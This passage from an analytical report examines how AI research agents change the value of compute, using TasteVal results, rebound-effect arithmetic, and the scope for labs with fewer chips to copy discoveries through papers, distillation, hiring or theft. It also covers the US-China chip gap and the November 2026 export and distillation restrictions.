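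The researchers recruited 24 human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the GPU time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so on average it could match in about 17 hours a result that took the best expert 40. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since then (interval 1.7 to 5 months).

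The quality of the final results has not accelerated in the same way. Measured against the expert's score, it doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Recent models have mainly become faster at reaching results that an expert could reach. This saves a lot of compute for a company that is satisfied with the expert's result, but less for one that wants the best result its budget allows.

The tasks also come with a quick and reliable score, which researchers at AI companies often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule in four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, while the best human experts measured the noise first and ignored any gain smaller than that noise. Skipping repeats saves compute, but a company that adopts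 a false improvement may waste compute on it in a much larger run.

None of the 540 classified solutions contained a newly invented component. The human experts didn't invent anything either. About 72 per cent of their solutions combined known methods, 20 per cent only tuned an existing recipe, and the rest changed a known method.

Each model ran one experiment at a time on one H100, so the multiplier of 2.3 measures how much sooner the model finished on the same hardware. It doesn't mean that a company could do the same research with fewer than half its chips. A company with half the chips could run only half as many experiments side by side, and the multiplier doesn't measure that loss.

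Agents can also use less compute on experiments by thinking longer, but the thinking itself requires chips. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working while its experiments ran, and it made more predictions about the results and searched the literature more widely. It used experiment compute about 1.4 times as efficiently, although the margin of error includes no improvement. The total cost rose by 53 per cent.

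A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, of which at most $100 was for GPU time. On problems this small, the models cost more than the experiments, and saving 23 hours on one H100 is worth only about $57. Better judgement saves more money when the experiments are large. Saving 23 hours on 1,000 H100s would be worth about $57,000, and the experiment wouldn't require 1,000 times as much reasoning from the model.

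The effect on the speed of AI progress depends on how much of the research people still do. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that a fully automated company could probably sustain accelerating algorithmic progress if the choice of experiments kept improving at the recent rate. If a third of its research spending still went to people, it could not sustain this acceleration once experiments accounted for more than about 30 per cent of the spending. They call the calculation a naive extrapolation, because research at AI companies uses far more hardware and includes choosing which problems to work on.

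### When total demand rises

If each discovery takes fewer experiments, a company can make the same discoveries with less compute. But each discovery also costs less, so the company may want more of them, including some that weren't worth the cost before. Economists call this a rebound effect. William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when more efficient steam engines were increasing Britain's use of coal.

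Agents add to this effect by doing the human part of each experiment more cheaply. The outcome depends on three numbers:

- q is the factor by which better choices reduce the number of experiments per discovery.
- v is the factor by which the full cost of one experiment falls, including the work of designing, coding and interpreting it.
- d is the percentage increase in the discoveries a company pays for when their cost falls by 1 per cent.

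A discovery becomes qv times cheaper, so for a constant d the company makes (qv)^d times as many. Each one takes 1/q as many experiments as before. The total number of experiments therefore changes by a factor of

(qv)^d / q

This is above 1, and demand for experiment compute rises, if

d > ln q / (ln q + ln v)

If agents choose experiments better but don't make each one cheaper, v is 1 and demand rises only if d is above 1. If they make experiments cheaper but don't choose them better, q is 1 and demand rises if d is positive.

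Suppose an experiment costs $100, with $45 for chips and $55 for researchers' time, the same proportions as the exponents in Greenblatt's formula. If agents do the researchers' part for a tenth of the price, an experiment costs $50.50 and v is 1.98. If the agents also choose experiments as well as Opus 5.5 does in TasteVal, q is 2.3. The last column includes the chips that run the agents, assuming the whole $5.50 pays for them.

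| d | Discoveries | Experiments | All chips used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 21 | 9.0 | 10 |

All figures are multiples of the amount before agents took over. The company runs more experiments if d is above 0.55, and needs more chips in total if d is above about 0.47. When d is 1, the company spends the same amount on research as before, but all of it now goes on chips rather than 45 per cent of it, so the company uses 2.2 times as many.

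Nobody has measured d. It would be 1 if each doubling in the number of discoveries were worth the same to the company. The NanoGPT results fit this pattern over a limited range, because the newer agents gained about the same amount from each doubling of their spending, up to a few thousand dollars. But d would be low if agents soon exhausted the improvements they can find by tuning and combining known methods. A pretraining plateau could also lower d, if cheaper discoveries about pretraining no longer led to noticeably better models. Competition raises d, because a company whose rivals make four times as many discoveries needs to make more of its own.

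Total demand for chips and the value of one more chip can also move differently. In Greenblatt's formula, choosing experiments 2.3 times as well has the same effect as having 2.3 times as much experiment compute. An additional chip then yields about 1.45 times (2.3^0.45) as much research, so each chip becomes more valuable even though each discovery needs fewer chips. In the more general formula with an elasticity of substitution s, choosing experiments better reduces the gain from an additional chip only if s is smaller than researchers' share of research spending. That might happen at a company where people are still the main expense and experiments can't easily replace their work, but it becomes less likely as agents make research work cheap.

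### What companies have done so far

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. This would fit a strong rebound effect, but OpenAI points out that its available compute also grew a lot over that period. Researchers may have run more experiments simply because they had more chips. The count also doesn't reflect the size of the experiments, and many small ones may use less compute than a few large ones.

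An unplanned test in the same month is better evidence that OpenAI had other uses for its chips. On 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research systems because the model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Researchers moved other work onto the chips, and the increase in GPUs assigned to other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

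If those chips had been worth little outside Astra, more of them would probably have stood idle. This supports the claim that a company moves freed chips to the next best use. But a week is a short time, and the chips were already paid for, so even a modestly useful experiment was better than none. We can't infer from this whether OpenAI would have bought new chips for that work.

TasteVal also suggests that AI models that are better at research can make good use of more compute. Only 21 per cent of GPT-5's runs improved their solution after the first 30 GPU-hours, compared with 43 per cent of Fable 5.1's. Older models often stopped finding new approaches and kept adjusting the settings of their first solution. A company using one of these older models would gain little from a larger compute budget, while one with a newer model has more reason to pay for the extra hours.

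These results make it more likely that automation raises total demand for chips, but they don't establish it. To find out, a company could give some research teams better agents while keeping their compute fixed, then see how much more compute those teams asked for and what they achieved with it. The company would also have to count the compute used in failed experiments.

Better agents help a country short of chips get more research out of the chips it has. They don't reduce its disadvantage if the leading country's agents are equally good, because the leader's research per chip then rises just as much. If the TasteVal trend applied to research at AI companies, and one long experiment were interchangeable with several short ones, having one-fifth as much compute for experiments as the leader would be equivalent to using agents about seven months older. Given the margin of error on the doubling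 time, the figure could be anywhere from four months to almost a year.

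## Whether labs with fewer chips can copy what others discover

Companies with few chips can use what other companies' experiments discover, for example that a certain way of scoring answers works well in reinforcement learning, without repeating the search. Denain and Wu point out that if most research compute goes into exploration, a competitor that learns what worked could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. The large share of compute that leading companies use for experiments supports the view that chips will stay valuable, but the larger that share is, the more a copier could save.

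### How much a copier would have to skip

Suppose a leading company uses 100 units of compute to develop a model, 10 for the final run and 90 for experiments and related work. These are roughly OpenAI's proportions in 2024. A rival with 1/k as much compute wants to train the same model, and copying lets it skip a share x of the experiments. It has enough compute if

10 + 90(1 − x) ≤ 100/k

| Leader's advantage (k) | Rival's compute | Share of experiments the rival must skip |
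|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 56% |
| 3.5 | 29 | 79% |
| 9 | 11 | 99% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% |

Parrack estimates a 3.5-fold gap between leading American and Chinese companies. With that gap, the Chinese company would have to skip about four fifths of the experiments. Smaller companies face a wider gap. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. At that ratio, a rival could barely afford the final run and would have nothing left to check what it had copied.

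Chinese companies don't seem to skip that much research. Going by the final-run shares given earlier, for every dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other research compute, Z.ai $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40. By this measure, MiniMax spent 64 per cent less than OpenAI but Z.ai only 24 per cent less, and the margins of error are wide.

Leading companies can copy discoveries too. Epoch AI notes that if a method saves everyone the same proportion of compute, a tenfold gap between companies stays tenfold. Copying makes up for a shortage of chips only to the extent that it helps companies with fewer chips more than it helps the leaders.

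### Papers and open-weight models

A published paper gives a rival the method and some evidence that it works, so the rival doesn't have to test the ideas that failed. In the earlier illustration, one idea in 50 works and each test takes 10^24 FLOP, so the discoverer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A rival that repeats the successful test three times uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 6 per cent as much. The rival still has to adapt the method to different data and hardware, check that it works in larger runs, and train the model.

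Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for other labs to reproduce it. OpenAI didn't publish the method behind o1, its first reasoning model, but several other companies released reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. A small academic team also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

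Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. The leaders also benefit from published papers, since they can use DeepSeek's methods on many more chips than DeepSeek has.

A company can copy more from an open-weight model than from a paper because it can build on the finished parameters and skip pretraining. Reinforcement learning can still take more chip-time than pretraining did, as it did at Reflection AI. The parameters reveal little about the training data or the failed experiments, so a company can't learn from them how to pretrain a better model.

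Open-weight models currently do little to bring American discoveries to China, because the best ones are mostly Chinese. They mainly help weaker companies, in China and elsewhere, catch up with the leading Chinese companies.

### Distillation

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, transfers skills without revealing the methods that produced them. The stronger model learned to write its solutions through long trial and error, and a developer who trains a model on those solutions can skip part of that process.

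DeepSeek tested this by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions with four answer choices each.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
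| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's ability on MATH but scored little above the 25 per cent expected from guessing on the GPQA science questions. Epoch AI calculates that without distillation, reaching a given GPQA score would take several times as much pretraining compute, and reaching a given MATH score would take a hundred times as much or more. A company that wants one narrow skill can therefore save far more compute than one that wants a model as broadly capable as the teacher.

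There is less evidence on broad capability. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Other improvements contributed, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit for distillation. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. For example, a threefold saving would shrink a tenfold gap to 3.3-fold, and Parrack's 3.5-fold gap between leading companies to about 1.2-fold.

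Distilling a model doesn't take much text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, which may have collected 100 billion tokens from them. At the earlier figure of 1,000 tokens per chip per second, an efficient model could write that many tokens in about 1,160 chip-days. That is a trivial amount of compute for an AI company, so MiniMax's gain was the quality of Claude's answers.

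Reasoning well in many different settings usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, so a lab that copies others still needs chips for that training. Distilled models may also do well on the benchmarks their developers targeted and worse elsewhere. And a lab can distil only from models it can access, so if the leader keeps its best model for internal use or sells it only to selected customers, the copying lab has to distil from a weaker one.

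### Hiring and theft

People who move to another lab bring knowledge that papers leave out, including which ideas failed and how to tell early that a training run is going wrong. This could spare the new lab many experiments. But the knowledge becomes outdated, and the new lab still has to train the models.

Companies with more chips seem to have an advantage in hiring. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and still earn about twice as much after adjusting for living costs. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that Chinese researchers also move to the United States because they get much more compute there. If so, a shortage of chips makes it harder for Chinese companies to hire the people who could help them manage with fewer chips.

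Labs with fewer chips can copy the most through theft. Stolen code and notes would show a rival how to build a model, and stolen parameters would give it the model itself, so the rival would need chips only to run the model. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND study to support the view that the leading companies are not on course to secure their models against a foreign government.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in 2025 that most advances made in the US or China quickly spread to the other country or are stolen by it. On that view, both countries have roughly the same algorithms, so the quality of each country's models depends mainly on its compute. If copying works well in both directions, chips become more important for what can't be copied, such as the size of training runs and the number of agents.

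### How many chips China has

Estimates of the compute gap between the United States and China are fairly close. In May 2025, RAND put the American share of compute at 77 per cent and the Chinese share at 12 per cent, a ratio of 6.4 to 1. Wang's figure for November 2026 is about 7 to 1, and Parrack's is about 9 to 1. Rhodium Group puts the ratio at 6 to 1 without stricter enforcement of export controls.

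Smuggling makes all these figures less certain. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly equivalent to a million H100s. An estimate that misses many of these chips overstates the gap.

Single sites are easier to check. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling units in satellite pictures, worked out how much heat these could remove, and concluded that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. They inferred which chips were inside from Huawei's chip sales. Three of the buildings were running, with about 113,000 Huawei chips that together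 equal 81,000 H100s (90 per cent interval 36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing capacity.

Yet Horinger is large enough for a serious training run. If its chips ran as efficiently as H100s do in training, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, enough for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, in about five weeks. A Chinese company that knew exactly what to train could probably find the chips for the final run, but it would have more trouble finding enough for all the experiments, agents and customers as well.

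Domestic production won't fill the gap soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is weaker.

### How far behind Chinese models are

In April 2026 Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by "several months or more". Wang put the lag at six to nine months in November. At the end of that month the commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described the American lead as growing from between three and six months to nine. These are rough judgements, and the size of the gap also depends on whether one counts models that American companies haven't released.

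Epoch AI found that Chinese models had not fallen far behind on its capability index by April. It guesses, with low confidence, that the capability gap has stayed about the same because the compute gap has too. Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief executive at the time, thought the gap might be widening.

A steady lag would fit this explanation, but it would also fit copying. If Chinese companies reproduced every American advance after eight months, they would always be eight months behind, whatever the ratio of chips. In the earlier calculation, a rival that discovers everything itself lags by seven or 14 months, depending on how fast research input grows. A lag of six to nine months is therefore consistent with a lot of copying or with very little.

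Telling the two explanations apart would require a case in which access to chips changed but opportunities for copying did not, or the reverse.

### What DeepSeek-V3 did and did not show

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was for a long time the best-known evidence that a company could do without many chips. Its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with export controls. The final run of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, about 11 times as many. At $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek's run would have cost $5.6 million, and many commentators treated roughly that figure as the cost of developing the model.

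But that figure covers only the final run, and DeepSeek said it left out earlier research and experiments. The total isn't known outside the company, but if the final run was 10 to 23 per cent of it, as at the three companies in Denain and Wu's comparison, DeepSeek would have used 12 to 29 million chip-hours in all.

V3 is also poor evidence for copying, because some of the savings came from DeepSeek's own inventions. A company with few chips has some reason to try unusual designs, since it loses less when a small run fails than a leading company does when a huge one fails. Josephson argues that the methods that gave V3 the most help work best at large scale, so DeepSeek needed a good number of chips to benefit from them. V3 shows that a company under export controls could train a strong model cheaply once it knew how, but not how many chips it took to work that out.

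### The events of November 2026

In November 2026, Chinese companies' access to chips and their opportunities for copying changed at the same time. Until then, they had often rented Nvidia chips abroad, which let them use the chips without importing them. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report that chips rented this way were crucial to developing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

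The new US licensing rule for data centres abroad, which took effect on 19 November, covers those that provide companies from China and other embargoed countries with more computing power than about 750 H100s. At the speed this report assumes, 750 H100s would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 FLOP but only four days for a test of 10^23. As long as some data centres stay below the threshold, Chinese companies could still rent chips for many useful experiments, but they would find it much harder to rent enough for a large final run.

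OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil. In September, Anthropic had linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that the new safeguards slowed Moonshot down and that it switched to Google's and Meta's models. Safeguards at two companies therefore only partly hinder copying as long as other companies sell models that are nearly as good.

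On 26 November, Reuters reported delays at two Chinese companies, citing unnamed sources. According to the story, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Its next major model, Kimi K4, would then appear around mid-2027. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and then hoped to finish it by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. One source attributed the delay so far partly to safeguards against distillation.

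These reports suggest that both chips and copying matter to Chinese companies, but we can't determine from them how much each matters. Outsiders can't check what the sources know or whether they have an interest in a particular explanation. A company that wants the rule relaxed, or has fallen behind for other reasons, might want to blame Washington. It has less reason to reveal that it depends on American models, so the reports of copying are somewhat more believable.

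The timing also makes it hard to separate the causes. GLM-5.5 was due in the same month as the rule, so the rule can explain little of the delay up to then. The model's size may explain some of the delay, since it has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November. Moonshot's figure is a forecast of what would happen if it lost all its overseas compute, which goes further than the rule does.

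Even if a lack of chips did double the interval, we wouldn't know whether it slowed the experiments or the final run. Suppose that Moonshot normally spends four months on research and two on the final run. A year between models could then come about in several ways:

| What slows down | Research (months) | Final run (months) | Interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Only the final run | 4 | 8 | 12 |
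| Only the research | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Both equally | 8 | 4 | 12 |

If only the final run slows down, Moonshot could avoid the delay by training a smaller model, and after a plateau it would give up little by doing so. A plateau wouldn't help if the research slows down.

Comparing the two companies over the next year could provide better evidence. Moonshot depends on renting chips abroad, whereas Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre with Chinese chips. If the safeguards affect both about equally and Moonshot's delays are much longer, a lack of chips would be the most likely reason. But the comparison covers only two companies, which also differ in model size and in how they adapt. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe, and Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times its size.

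### When copying beats the argument for experiments

How far behind a copier stays depends on how long it takes to learn about a result and how long it takes to use it:

lag = t + w/n

Here t is the number of months before the copier learns what worked, w is the compute it needs for checks and the final run, in chip-months, and n is the number of chips it has. Suppose t is four months and w is 200,000 H100-months, which would cover a run of 10^26 FLOP and about as much again for checks.

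| Copier's chips (H100s) | Checks and training (months) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 8 | 12 |
| 50,000 | 4 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 5 |

Losing half its chips puts a copier with 50,000 chips four months further behind, but a copier with 200,000 only one month further behind. Export controls can therefore slow a copier a great deal, but only if they leave it with few chips relative to w. The number of experiments the leader ran isn't in the formula, because the copier doesn't repeat them.

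Copying defeats the argument that experiments keep chips valuable if the leader's results leak within months, a small number of tests can confirm them, and the rival is content to follow. Taking away the chips the rival would have used for exploration then does it little harm. A plateau in the size of training runs makes this more likely because, as in the critical-mass argument, w stops growing while n can keep growing, so the lag shrinks towards t.

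Copying works less well if progress has moved to reinforcement learning and the tests have to be nearly as large as the final run, because w is then much larger. Copying also can't put a rival in the lead. Epoch AI points out that catching up can make it easier to overtake later, but a lab has to make its own discoveries to overtake. Epoch AI doubts that companies with a tenth of the compute will make those discoveries faster than the leaders, since scaling laws, reasoning models and transformer-based language models all came from Google and OpenAI.

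### If discoveries come faster than they leak

Automated research could make copying less effective even if secrets leak as quickly as they do now, because an eight-month lag leaves a copier further behind when the leader improves faster. At the doubled pace that METR estimates for Anthropic, eight months brings as much progress as 16 months used to. If research became ten times as fast, the four months before a result leaked would bring more than three years of progress at the old pace, and a copier couldn't avoid that part of the delay by having more chips.

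Results might also leak more slowly if agents do the research, because agents don't move to other companies or talk to rivals at conferences, and an employee who leaves would know a smaller share of what thousands of agents had found. A company whose best model is worth more as a researcher than as a product has a reason not to sell access to it, and rivals couldn't distil it without access. Epoch AI says the benefits of running more and better AI researchers were noticeable in April but not yet decisive. It expects them to become decisive within a few years, which could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

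However, labs that copy can use agents too. Reconstructing a method from a few public hints mostly means combining and testing known techniques, which is what the agents in TasteVal did. Weaker agents may manage this even when they can't find new methods, and they could shorten both the search for the right recipe and the checks.

Theft would also become more valuable, because a rival that stole the leader's parameters could run the same automated researchers and continue the research itself, without waiting for further leaks. But given the 3.5-fold gap in chips between leading companies, the rival would have only two-sevenths as many agents and experiments as the leader if both divided their chips in the same way.
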